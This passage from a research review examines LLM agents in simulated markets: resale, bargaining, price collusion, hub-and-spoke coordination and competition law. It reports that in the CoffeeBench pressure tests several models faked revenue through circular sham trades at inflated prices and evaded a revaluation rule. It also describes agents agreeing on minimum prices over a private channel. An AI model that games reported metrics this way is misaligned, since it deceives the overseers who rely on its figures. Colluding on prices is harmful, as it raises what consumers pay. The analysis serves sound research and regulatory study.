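The market with the freest resale rules is *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulated coffee supply chain with six firms. Two farmers grow green coffee, two roasters process it and two retailers sell it to consumers. An LLM agent runs each firm, with $7,000 in cash, its own computer terminal and at most 20 market actions a day. Each agent tries to maximise its own net income over 90 simulated days, and can post listings, make offers and send private messages. In each main run, the model under test controls Roaster A and Claude Sonnet 5.5 controls the other five firms.

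Under the rules, "any business may buy and sell any item it holds", but the design places some firms in the middle. Retailers are middlemen because they buy roasted coffee and resell it to consumers, whom no other firm can reach. Roasters stand between farms and shops, although they also process the coffee. A spontaneous middleman would have to resell outside these assigned roles, for example by supplying green coffee to a rival roaster or roasted coffee to a rival shop.

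Most resale of this kind would be easy to recognise, because only farmers can grow coffee and only roasters can roast it. A roaster or retailer that sells green coffee must have bought it first. So must a farmer that sells roasted coffee, or a retailer that supplies another firm after using up its starting stock of 25 kilograms. Only resale between firms of the same type, such as a farmer selling the other farm's beans, requires checking the purchases more closely.

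Sugiura and colleagues do not count resales, but they report that in the main runs no model in charge of Roaster A ever traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. This rules out resale between the two roasters in all 24 runs (three for each of eight models), but not resale between the two retailers or by a farmer. The researchers have published complete logs of the agents' actions, so anyone could count the remaining cases.

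Even with free resale, a middleman would have struggled to find customers. Every prompt names all six firms and every firm can see all the listings, so no firm needs help finding a trading partner. Each resale also adds a day for delivery. A roaster can store only 120 kilograms, three days' output of one farm at full capacity.

A middleman still had two possible openings, timing and reliability. Bad weather cut the farms' output to 40% for a week, and a later festival quadrupled consumer demand for two weeks, so a firm with spare storage could have bought green coffee early and sold it when it was scarce. Farmer B produced more cheaply than Farmer A but shipped 35% of its orders two days late and often delivered less than it promised. Farmer A, which rarely shipped late, could have bought B's coffee and resold it with dependable delivery. The agents were not told that the farms differed in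 reliability, so a firm would have had to learn from experience that this service was worth offering.

Charging for an introduction would have been more awkward. Firms can pay invoices for goods but have no command for sending money on its own, so a firm would have to include its finder's fee in the price of some coffee.

One baseline shows how much a firm can gain from being the only route between others. A simple program ran Roaster A and did nothing for 90 days, so all coffee from the farms to the shops had to go through Roaster B. Roaster B earned an average of $15,700, about 90% of the combined net income of the five active firms. One retailer made $900 and the other roughly nothing, whereas retailers made between $7,400 and $18,400 each in every other condition. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, an essential go-between takes only an equal share of each trade, so Roaster B did much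 better than the model would suggest. But Roaster B did not create its position, since only roasters may roast and the researchers had made its one competitor inactive.

### Coffee sold in circles

The only resale that Sugiura and colleagues describe in detail was a sham. To study misconduct under pressure, they gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 for a 30-day run and told each that it would be replaced if it missed. No model had reached that figure as Roaster A without such pressure. GPT-6 Astra always ran Roaster A, and four different models took turns running Roaster B. The researchers did not tell either roaster about the other's target, but each could reveal its own.

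In one run, GPT-6 Astra played both roasters. On the first day, the two agents agreed to sell each other their starting stocks of roasted coffee, 30 kilograms each, at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each firm recorded $30,000 of revenue. Payment was due after 90 days, long after the run would end, so neither paid any cash.

The researchers call a pair of sales in opposite directions a circular trade. They also tested a target of $8,000 for net income, where a different trick works. Each roaster sells the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000 and records nearly all of it as profit. The kilogram it buys counts as stock worth $12,000, so its cost doesn't reduce the profit until the firm sells or uses it. An end-of-run revaluation, which writes stock down to its market price, removes most of the gain. The researchers tried the net-income target with and without this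 revaluation, and counted the runs, out of three, with a circular trade at an inflated price:

| Model running Roaster B | Revenue target | Net-income target, no revaluation | Net-income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time. With only three runs per pair, the exact counts mean little, but the difference between Sonnet and the other models under the revenue target is large. Results for a single model are also not enough, because GPT-6 Astra's schemes worked only with a willing partner.

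Circular trades would mislead anyone searching the records for intermediaries. The exchange of roasted coffee added $60,000 to the market's recorded trade, but the same two lots would have added about $1,000 at the market price. Each roaster still had 30 kilograms of roasted coffee afterwards, and no shop or consumer had received any. In a network that weights links by trade value, the roasters would look like the centre of the market. Roaster A's revenue averaged $34,514 in these runs, so selling one such lot for $30,000 would account for about 87% of it.

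The exchange of green coffee is even more misleading, because it fits the definition of resale. Roasters cannot grow coffee, so each had to buy its kilogram for about $7 before selling it for $12,000. A program that flagged every purchase followed by a sale at a higher price would label both firms very successful middlemen. But they were not acting as middlemen, because they only swapped equivalent goods instead of moving them towards a party that wanted them. The deal even disrupted real trade, as one roaster turned down orders from both retailers to avoid roasting its $12,000 kilogram.

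Researchers can correct for this by subtracting trade in one direction from trade in the other before they measure anyone's position, but here that would leave no trade to measure. CoffeeBench uses a related rule in its revaluation, calculating the market price without sales between firms that have also traded in the opposite direction.

The two GPT-6 Astra roasters also found a way around that rule. They stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end of the run. Without those sales, the rules cap the value of roasted specialty coffee at $80 a kilogram, and the roasters sold their stock to each other at that price. These sales don't appear in the table because the researchers count a price for this coffee as inflated only if it exceeds $120, which is 1.5 times the most that consumers would pay. The table may therefore understate how often the roasters traded in circles.

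In this setting, adding one sentence to the prompt eliminated the inflated trades in all three runs. The sentence either warned that an auditor would review all trades or banned sales without economic substance. Roaster A's revenue then fell to about $17,300. The prompt change halved measured trade volume, although the agents now sold only real goods, some of them below cost.

### Good bargainers are not brokers

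A strong model can earn so much from trading that it looks like a powerful intermediary. In CoffeeBench's main runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 as Roaster A and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, while the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, earned $5,577. Sonnet did better partly because it bargained hard. It offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, compared with 2% to 9% less for other models, and paid about $4 a kilogram for green coffee when the others paid $5 to $7.

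Sugiura and colleagues describe Sonnet's lead as "largely a transfer from its suppliers", the farmers. The two farms together earned $3,100 in Sonnet's runs and between about $5,000 and $13,000 in the other models' runs. The whole market earned $44,000 with Sonnet as Roaster A and $54,300 with GPT-6 Astra. Roaster A had the same place in the supply chain in every run, so the difference shows bargaining skill, not a new role.

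Sonnet looks more like a price-setter, since the farmers' asking prices fell furthest in its runs. But it could push prices down mainly because the researchers gave each farmer only two roasters to sell to.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy. Each employee then got an agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one counted. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

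All agents in two of the markets ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or sales.

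People whose agents got worse deals mostly did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus and Haiku agents almost identically. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus agent's results and 11 preferred their Haiku agent's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Every agent in Project Deal was an intermediary in the sense that it traded for its owner, but Anthropic assigned it that role, and each agent represented only one person. To become a broker among the agents, it would have had to bring two others together, for instance by telling a seller about a buyer and taking a cut, rather than just sell a bike for a higher price.

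Anthropic mentions no rule against relisting a purchase and reports no agent that did so. It notes that 161 items "sold at least twice", meaning that each found buyers in at least two of the four parallel markets, not that buyers resold them. A Haiku seller got $38 for a broken folding bike and an Opus seller got $65 for the same bike, but in different markets, so no agent could buy it in one and sell it in the other.

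The bargaining results still suggest how a reseller could have made money. Suppose an item would sell for $12 between two Haiku agents. If the average effects carried over, an Opus agent could buy it for $9.55 and resell it to another Haiku agent for $14.68, a margin of $5.13. Farboodi, Jarosch and Menzio describe this kind of middleman, who profits from bargaining power without helping anyone find a trading partner.

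But the reseller might not find a second buyer, and at these prices it would need a 65% chance of finding one to break even. The agents in the real market made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, so fewer than four in ten items sold. An item that had already attracted one buyer would probably do better than average, but reselling it would still have been risky. The agents' instructions also came from interviews about what their owners wanted, not from a general order to make a profit. The lack of resellers in Project Deal is therefore weak evidence about what profit-seeking agents would do.

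### Swaps that need a third party

Barter can create a need for middlemen when no two people want each other's goods. Suppose Ana has a crime novel and wants a biography, Ben has the biography and wants a cookbook, and Cleo has the cookbook and wants the crime novel. No two of them can swap and both get what they want. But Ben's agent could accept the crime novel, which Ben doesn't want, and trade it to Cleo's agent for the cookbook. Everyone would then have the book they wanted, and Ben's agent would have acted as a middleman for one trade. Ng and Shen's barter market didn't have this problem, because any two agents with different goods each wanted what the other had.

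In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. Each employee brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. The agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. Anthropic also reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did.

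Anthropic concludes that the agents' limited knowledge of the people they represented hurt the market more than poor trading did. Each person ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's guess. The two rankings ordered 61% of pairs of books the same way, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation.

Poor information makes a chain of swaps harder to start. Ben's agent has to be fairly sure that Cleo wants the crime novel before it gives up the biography. It could ask Cleo's agent, but that agent may have misjudged Cleo's taste. If Cleo's agent turns the novel down, Ben is left with a book he doesn't want.

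A researcher could use the rankings to look for such chains. One sign would be an agent that accepts a book its owner ranks below the one it gives up, then trades that book for something better. But an agent that misjudged its owner's taste and later found a better offer would leave the same record. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to check the agent's messages from before the first swap for a plan to pass the book on.

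## Do agents come to set prices together, and can an intermediary coordinate them?

An agent that resells nothing can still change what everyone pays, because its rivals may watch its price and respond to it. In many simulated markets, LLM agents end up charging well above the competitive level without being told to collude. There is less evidence that one agent leads the others to those prices, and hardly any on what happens when rival LLM agents share an intermediary.

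### Two sellers and a price cut

In the Bertrand pricing game, sellers set their prices at the same time and buyers then choose. If the goods are identical, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, so rivals keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. Many LLM experiments use a gentler version in which the products differ slightly and the more expensive seller keeps some customers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let seller *i* sell this many units in each round:

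$$q_i = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1}$$

Here *p* is a seller's price, and the 1 in the denominator accounts for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1. With two sellers, A and B, the formula gives these profits:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| 1.66 | 1.66 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
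| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. If B charges that much, A does best by cutting its price to 1.66, which earns it 7.3 more. B then has a reason to cut too, and the cuts continue until both charge the competitive price of 1.47, where neither can gain by changing its price alone.

Repetition changes the calculation. If B answers the cut by charging 1.47 from then on, A gains 7.3 once and afterwards loses 11.4 in every round. A will therefore keep the high price if it cares enough about later rounds and expects B to notice a cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the condition for a simplified game:

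$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-C+\rho\,(C-N)}$$

The discount factor δ is the value of a profit in the next round relative to the same profit now. *C* is the profit when both keep the high price, *D* is the profit from undercutting, *N* is the competitive profit, and ρ is the chance that the rival detects a price cut. With the profits in the table, A needs a δ of at least 0.39 to keep the high price if B always notices a cut, and at least 0.86 if B notices only one cut in ten.

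Suppose both sellers now charge 1.92. A may have raised its price first and B followed, which would make A a price leader. Both may have gradually reached that price by copying each other, with neither leading. Or A may have proposed a minimum price in a private message and B accepted, which is an explicit agreement. The final prices are identical in all three cases, so a researcher has to look at the order of the price changes and at the messages. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of coordination, since two fully competitive sellers would also charge the same price, 1.47.

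### Innocent instructions, high prices

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents play this game for 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profits, but did not know the demand formula or that its rival was a program. After each round, it wrote down plans and insights for its next turn.

Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first also warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. Over the last 50 rounds, they averaged 1.69 with the second prompt. They were substantially higher with the first, sometimes above 1.92, and profits were close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues also checked whether the second prompt had given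 the agents new information, and found that agents with the first prompt already knew that undercutting sells more.

The researchers tested whether fear of a price war mattered by rewinding the runs, erasing an agent's notes and inserting a plan to avoid a price war. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Inserting a plan to undercut lowered them by about as much. Erasing the notes may also have affected prices, but it can't explain why the two kinds of plan moved them in opposite directions.

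A third prompt told agents that early profits are better than late ones, which should make collusion harder. The average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. Two years after the original experiment, GPT-5.2 agents given the first prompt averaged 1.79, so high prices are not limited to one older model.

Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, so competition should have driven their profits close to zero. Each agent's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the agents were told that lower winning bids bring higher profits, but only 0.6% when they were told that higher bids win more often.

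### Dividing the market

Rivals can also avoid competing by selling different things. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms could each make the same two goods. In the main setting, firm A's unit costs were 40 for the first good and 50 for the second, and firm B's were the reverse. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity.

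If both firms compete in both goods, each good sells for 63.3 and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only the good it can produce more cheaply, and makes the monopoly quantity of 60, each good sells for 70 and each firm earns 1,800. B could still gain by cheating. If it also made 20 units of A's good, it would earn an extra 200 that round, and A would earn 600 less.

In a typical run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the goods completely between them, and neither re-entered a market it had left. Consumer surplus, the difference between what goods are worth to buyers and what buyers pay, fell to 73% of the competitive level. Full monopoly in both goods would have reduced it to 67%. Lin and colleagues interpret the agents' restraint as an implicit understanding that re-entry would provoke retaliation.

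Specialisation alone is not collusion, however. It is efficient for each firm to make the good it can produce more cheaply, as long as it doesn't use its position to restrict supply. Many of the six models in the study divided the market, but only a few also limited production at consumers' expense. The firms divided the market even when their costs differed by just 1, so they didn't need a large cost advantage. But when costs did differ, each firm could tell which good to choose, which made coordination easier than it would be between interchangeable agents.

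### A private channel and a public board

None of these agents could talk to each other, but some could in a Bertrand game that Anthropic described in August 2026. Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The roasters in CoffeeBench also made explicit deals, but these were sham sales to inflate revenue.

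When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but gives no prices for this version of the experiment. Identical sellers would also match to the penny if they had competed their prices down to just above cost. The private messages are much better evidence of collusion, because they record an offer and its acceptance. The experiment also doesn't show whether the same agent usually made the first proposal.

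### Does one agent lead?

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on leadership. Four sellers played 200 rounds of a version of the game with the same demand formula. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four. Lee ran each combination 20 times. In the table, an index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means the profits of a joint monopoly.

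| Sellers | Collusion index | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 |

GPT's figure is negative because many customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed fiercely. Its average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers.

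Lee calls Gemini an anchor. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, then mostly froze in markets without GPT. Because Gemini's prices started highest and stopped falling early, its markets tended to freeze at a higher level. Claude and DeepSeek sellers made more profit than the Gemini sellers they were paired with, but GPT sellers made less. In the markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that gap was enough to give DeepSeek noticeably higher profits. After round 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time. Economists have long expected price leaders to lose sales to followers that charge slightly less.

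The same thing happened when Fish and colleagues gave two agents different prompts. The agent whose prompt encouraged higher prices charged more, and its rival earned more.

But Gemini is a price leader only in a loose sense. Its opening price of 3.00 never varied, which looks more like a habit than a strategy. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Lee did not test whether other sellers followed when one changed its price. None of the separate effects of mixing two models is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The ranking of models by profit is also less consistent than Lee suggests, since DeepSeek earned more than Claude when the two were paired, but Claude earned slightly more in the market with one of each model.

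Keppo and colleagues also report a price leader when they paired a DeepSeek model of 32 billion parameters with one of 14 billion. In the run they describe in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and gradually moved toward it. After the smaller model settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one dropped to 1.75 to win more customers. The leader ended up with a lower price than its follower, the reverse of Lee's pattern. The pair took an average of 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two large models, but reached almost the same price.

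The way a company connects its model to the market can also determine who leads on price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers offering identical goods. When both sellers were copies of an agent that saw the full price history and posted a price every round, prices stayed high. When both were copies of an agent that saw only a summary and updated a set of probabilities over possible prices every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. The researchers also paired the full-history agent with one that chose probabilities every round and could not see its rival's prices. The full-history agent sometimes posted a high price, and its rival learned to stay just below it. The full-history agent then occasionally cut its price to win back customers before raising it again.

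These studies identify models, prompts and interfaces that tend to produce high prices, but none reports that one of several interchangeable agents became a stable leader. Where one agent did lead, the differences that made it lead existed before the first round.

### More sellers, buyers who bid and a power grid to fall back on

Economists expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows, because each seller gains more by undercutting the others. In Lee's four-seller market, a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others hold theirs raises its profit by about 70%. In the two-seller example, the best possible cut raises profit by only 22%.

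Keppo and colleagues tested between two and five copies of the larger DeepSeek model, ten times each. They report prices 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. But they measured every market against 1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the demand formula gives a lower competitive price and a higher monopoly price, so a fairer measure is how far agents moved from one to the other:

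| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' average price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Collusion still weakens beyond three sellers, but it does not come close to disappearing at five. The last row may even understate it, because those markets never settled and the figure uses the lowest price in the final round. Three sellers reached the full monopoly price, so collusion does not decline steadily from two sellers upwards. With four sellers, Lee's all-Claude and all-Gemini markets also colluded more than Keppo's, which suggests that the choice of model matters as much as the number of sellers.

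Market rules can matter more than either. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both make offers, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a classic experiment of this kind with 11 buyers and 11 sellers in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. The competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00. Human traders came close to it within five rounds, but no group of LLM agents fully matched them.

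GPT-5.4 agents made only two to four trades per round, at average prices between $1.82 and $2.13, because they kept improving their own offers by a cent instead of accepting someone else's. They missed between a third and almost two thirds of the possible gains, but their failures did not look like a sellers' cartel. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the competitive outcome, with prices falling from $2.33 to $2.13.

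Struski and colleagues argue that high prices are harder to attribute to collusion because LLM agents may simply be bad at reaching the competitive price. This is a fair objection to studies that report only prices, but it is less persuasive against Fish and colleagues, whose agents earned close to the highest possible joint profit. Agents that price badly should usually earn less, as Lee's GPT sellers did.

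*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) studies a market in which ten households with solar panels sold electricity to ten others through a double auction. All 20 used GPT-5 mini. A buyer that found no seller paid the grid 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a seller that found no buyer got 10 cents from the grid. Over 100 rounds, the price rose steadily from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Compared with trading with the grid, a buyer's saving fell from about 6 cents to 2, while a seller's gain rose from about 4 to 8.

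The researchers attribute the climb to the buyers' outside option. Buyers would rather pay 18 cents than 20, so they keep accepting, and sellers learn that they can ask for more. But the sellers' outside option was just as bad. They would rather accept 12 cents than 10, so by the same reasoning buyers could push the price down. The outside options therefore explain the limits on the price, but not why it rose. It may have risen because GPT-5 mini bargains harder as a seller than as a buyer.

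Lotfi and colleagues compare the price with an equilibrium of 15 cents, halfway between the limits. However, if all households trade equal amounts, any common price from 10 to 20 cents can be an equilibrium, because a buyer that bids less than everyone else, or a seller that asks for more, is left without a partner. So a price of 18 cents is bad for buyers but doesn't by itself show that the sellers coordinated. The study doesn't report that any single seller led the rise.

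### How a hub can align its spokes

Rivals that never contact each other can still coordinate through someone they all deal with. In hub-and-spoke collusion, the hub is an intermediary such as a supplier, platform or software company, and the rivals are the spokes. It typically works like this:

1. Each rival gives the hub private information, such as its sales and planned prices, or lets the hub set its prices.
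2. The hub combines what it receives and can see the whole market, which no single rival can.
3. It sends each rival a recommended price, a limit on discounts or a finished decision.
4. Each rival follows the recommendation because it expects the others to do the same.
5. The hub notices when a rival deviates, and may warn the others or adjust their prices.

Suppose sellers A and B both hire the same pricing agent. If the agent maximises their combined profit, it will recommend 1.92 to both. If it instead finds the best price for each client given what the other charges, it will recommend 1.47. Whether sharing an adviser raises prices therefore depends on the adviser's objective and on how it uses one client's data when advising the other.

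Even a hub that recommends nothing could support collusion by making price cuts visible. In the earlier calculation, sellers that detect one cut in ten need a discount factor of at least 0.86 to sustain the monopoly price. If a shared data service shows them every cut, 0.39 is enough.

Keppo and colleagues tested a related case, in which one agent saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own data. Prices were 7% above the competitive level, compared with 22% when both agents could see everything. The agent that saw only its own data kept its price at about 1.60 and did not respond to its rival's attempts to raise prices. With GPT-5 mini, the same change reduced the markup only from 57% to 42%. Keppo and colleagues reasonably interpret these results as support for action against data sharing, but their agents saw past prices, not each other's private sales data, and no hub collected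 or processed the information. None of the LLM pricing experiments described here gave rivals a common adviser.

### A platform, six sellers and a shopping agent

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) models an intermediary between sellers and buyers. Six sellers offer products of different quality on a platform, and a shopping agent chooses for the consumer. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on what sellers pay. It also hands out badges and can place decoy products. Sellers decide how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to an AI reader.

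No part of the main simulation runs an LLM. The platform and sellers use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that records how much profit each action has brought. The shopping agent is a fixed formula:

$$U_i = \alpha q_i - \beta p_i + B_i$$

*U* is how attractive product *i* looks to the agent, *q* is its quality and *p* its price. The constants α and β set how much quality and price matter. *B* adds the effect of biases, such as a preference for products near the top of the list. Affonso set these biases to match published tests of LLMs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time.

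The consumer's benefit is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Compared with an honest ranking and no manipulation, it fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers did. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than the 17.4% fall that adding the two effects would give.

The difference comes from how the platform ranks sellers. High-quality sellers have higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions, so manipulation does little harm while the platform ranks by quality. When payment determines the ranking, weak products can buy the positions the shopping agent favours. In tests with a fixed ranking rule, the sellers' learning helped consumers as long as payment counted for no more than two thirds of the ranking. When only payment counted, the sellers' learning reduced consumers' benefit by 69%. Affonso describes this as a switch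 with no middle ground, but tested no payment weights between 67% and 100%.

This is "collusion" only in a loose sense. The sellers compete for the top positions, and the platform and sellers neither communicate nor respond to each other's choices. They profit from the same weakness in the shopping agent. Affonso also says this, and gives it as a reason competition law would miss the harm. The model shows how much power an intermediary gets from controlling what others see, but not how an intermediary emerges, because the designer created the platform and gave it that control.

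### What competition law asks for

Competition law in the European Union and the United States generally allows a firm to observe its rivals' prices and adapt to them independently. To prove unlawful collusion, an authority needs evidence of coordination, such as an agreement. Statistical screens can identify suspicious prices but can't supply that evidence on their own.

The Eturas case, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in January 2016, shows what such evidence can look like when rivals communicate only through software. Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In 2009 its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system saying that discounts would be limited to 3%, and the software then applied the limit. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but they had to take extra steps to do so. The Lithuanian competition authority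 fined Eturas and 30 agencies.

The Court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, a form of coordination short of a formal agreement. Proof that Eturas had sent the message was not enough on its own to show that an agency had read it. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the limit, reporting it to the authorities or providing other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts.

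In the United States, the main example is RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice and eight states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and leases, and that its software used this data to recommend prices to all of them. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, subject to court approval. The settlement would stop the software from using competitors' private data to calculate current rents, and would let RealPage train its models only on private data that is at least a year old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

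Renters had filed their own suits. In December 2023 the judge let the main suit proceed, giving weight to the claim that each landlord had supplied private data knowing that its competitors did the same. In October 2025 more than two dozen companies agreed to pay over $141 million to settle. The settlements did not determine liability, so it is unknown how a court would finally have ruled on the alleged agreement.

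Of the LLM experiments, Anthropic's experiment with a private channel comes closest to what the law prohibits, because the agents wrote to each other and accepted minimum prices. The law is much harder to apply to agents that only match public prices. In Eturas, a person could have read the message, but an LLM agent might read and act on such a message without anyone at the company knowing. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official's warning to firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance," but it is unsettled what the company should be taken to have known.

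It would also be difficult to assign responsibility based on profits. Lee points out that the seller that raises the price is not the one that profits most, so an authority that looked for the most profitable seller would find one that had followed the increase.

### Is a shared model a hub?

Many rival companies may soon use the same few language models to set their prices. Whether this makes a model's provider a hub depends on what information passes between the rivals through it.

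| Arrangement | What connects the rivals | Is there a common intermediary? |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, separate accounts and prompts | Similar habits from the same training | No |
| Same ready-made pricing agent, separate data | The vendor's prompt and updates | Possibly, since the vendor can move all prices at once |
| Same pricing service with pooled private data | Information from each rival | Yes |
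| One agent sets every rival's price | A single decision-maker | Yes, with direct control |

The experiments with copies of one model belong in the first two rows. Fish and colleagues ensured that the provider could not train on their agents' queries, which rules out one possible hidden channel. Their two agents had the same model and prompt, but only prices passed between them. Lee's Gemini sellers all opened at 3.00 without exchanging anything. A shared model might lead sellers to the same price without a broker, just as a shared pricing textbook might.

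Sharing a model can still help rivals coordinate, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. An agent can more easily predict a competitor that reasons as it does, and a price that seems natural to one copy will probably seem natural to the others. Yet in another of Anthropic's experiments, copies playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Lee's GPT copies never settled on a price, and a group of two Gemini and two Claude sellers colluded more than four copies of either model. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested pairs from different providers in a Cournot market and, according to Lee, found about as much collusion as in pairs of the same model.

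Algorithms simpler than language models can also keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues found that two copies of UCB, a learning rule that favours options it has tried less often, kept prices near the maximum for as long as the researchers observed them.

The second row is the hardest to classify. Fish and colleagues note that users can already share ready-made pricing chatbots, so competing sellers could easily have identical instructions. A shared prompt could act as a common recommendation even if its author never sees anyone's sales. The researchers also quote a law firm that warns companies against adopting software on the understanding that rivals will use it too and that it will help stabilise prices. On that view, the danger comes from what the companies know and expect, as it did in Eturas.

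An experimenter could test whether a shared service is acting as a hub by changing one seller's private sales data while keeping all public prices fixed. If the other seller's price changes, information must be reaching its agent through the shared service. If that price changes only after the first seller posts a new one, the two agents are just reacting to the market in similar ways.

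## What harm could a few central agents do, and what would limit it?

A pricing service that pools rivals' private data can raise prices across a market. Central agents could also charge for access, filter or distort information, shift the conventions that others follow, or disconnect a whole network if they fail. Researchers have seen some of these harms among LLM agents, but mostly from agents that the researchers themselves had put in powerful positions.

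### What a good intermediary is worth

Ten agents need 45 links to reach each other directly, but only nine if one of them acts as a hub. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from Google DeepMind, describes how such an agent might be worth paying. Robot A offers to pay nearby robot B for a job. B can't tell whether the price is fair, so it pays agent C, which knows where other robots are, for a summary of the wider situation. B may then find a better use of its time, and A learns what the job is worth.

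Some companies already use agents as brokers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of HappyRobot, whose agents negotiate freight rates and handle bookings for firms such as DHL. The carriers they deal with are still mostly people. An agent that vouches for others can be valuable too. In Ng and Shen's barter market, honest agents earned 29% more when a free escrow service was available. Banning intermediaries would lose these gains, so it makes more sense to limit their power.

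### Charging for access

Agent C can charge more than its costs as long as its customers would do worse without it. Its position may also strengthen over time, because A and B can send C their own sensor data. Each customer's data then improves the summary that C sells to the next one, and a new rival without that data has less to offer.

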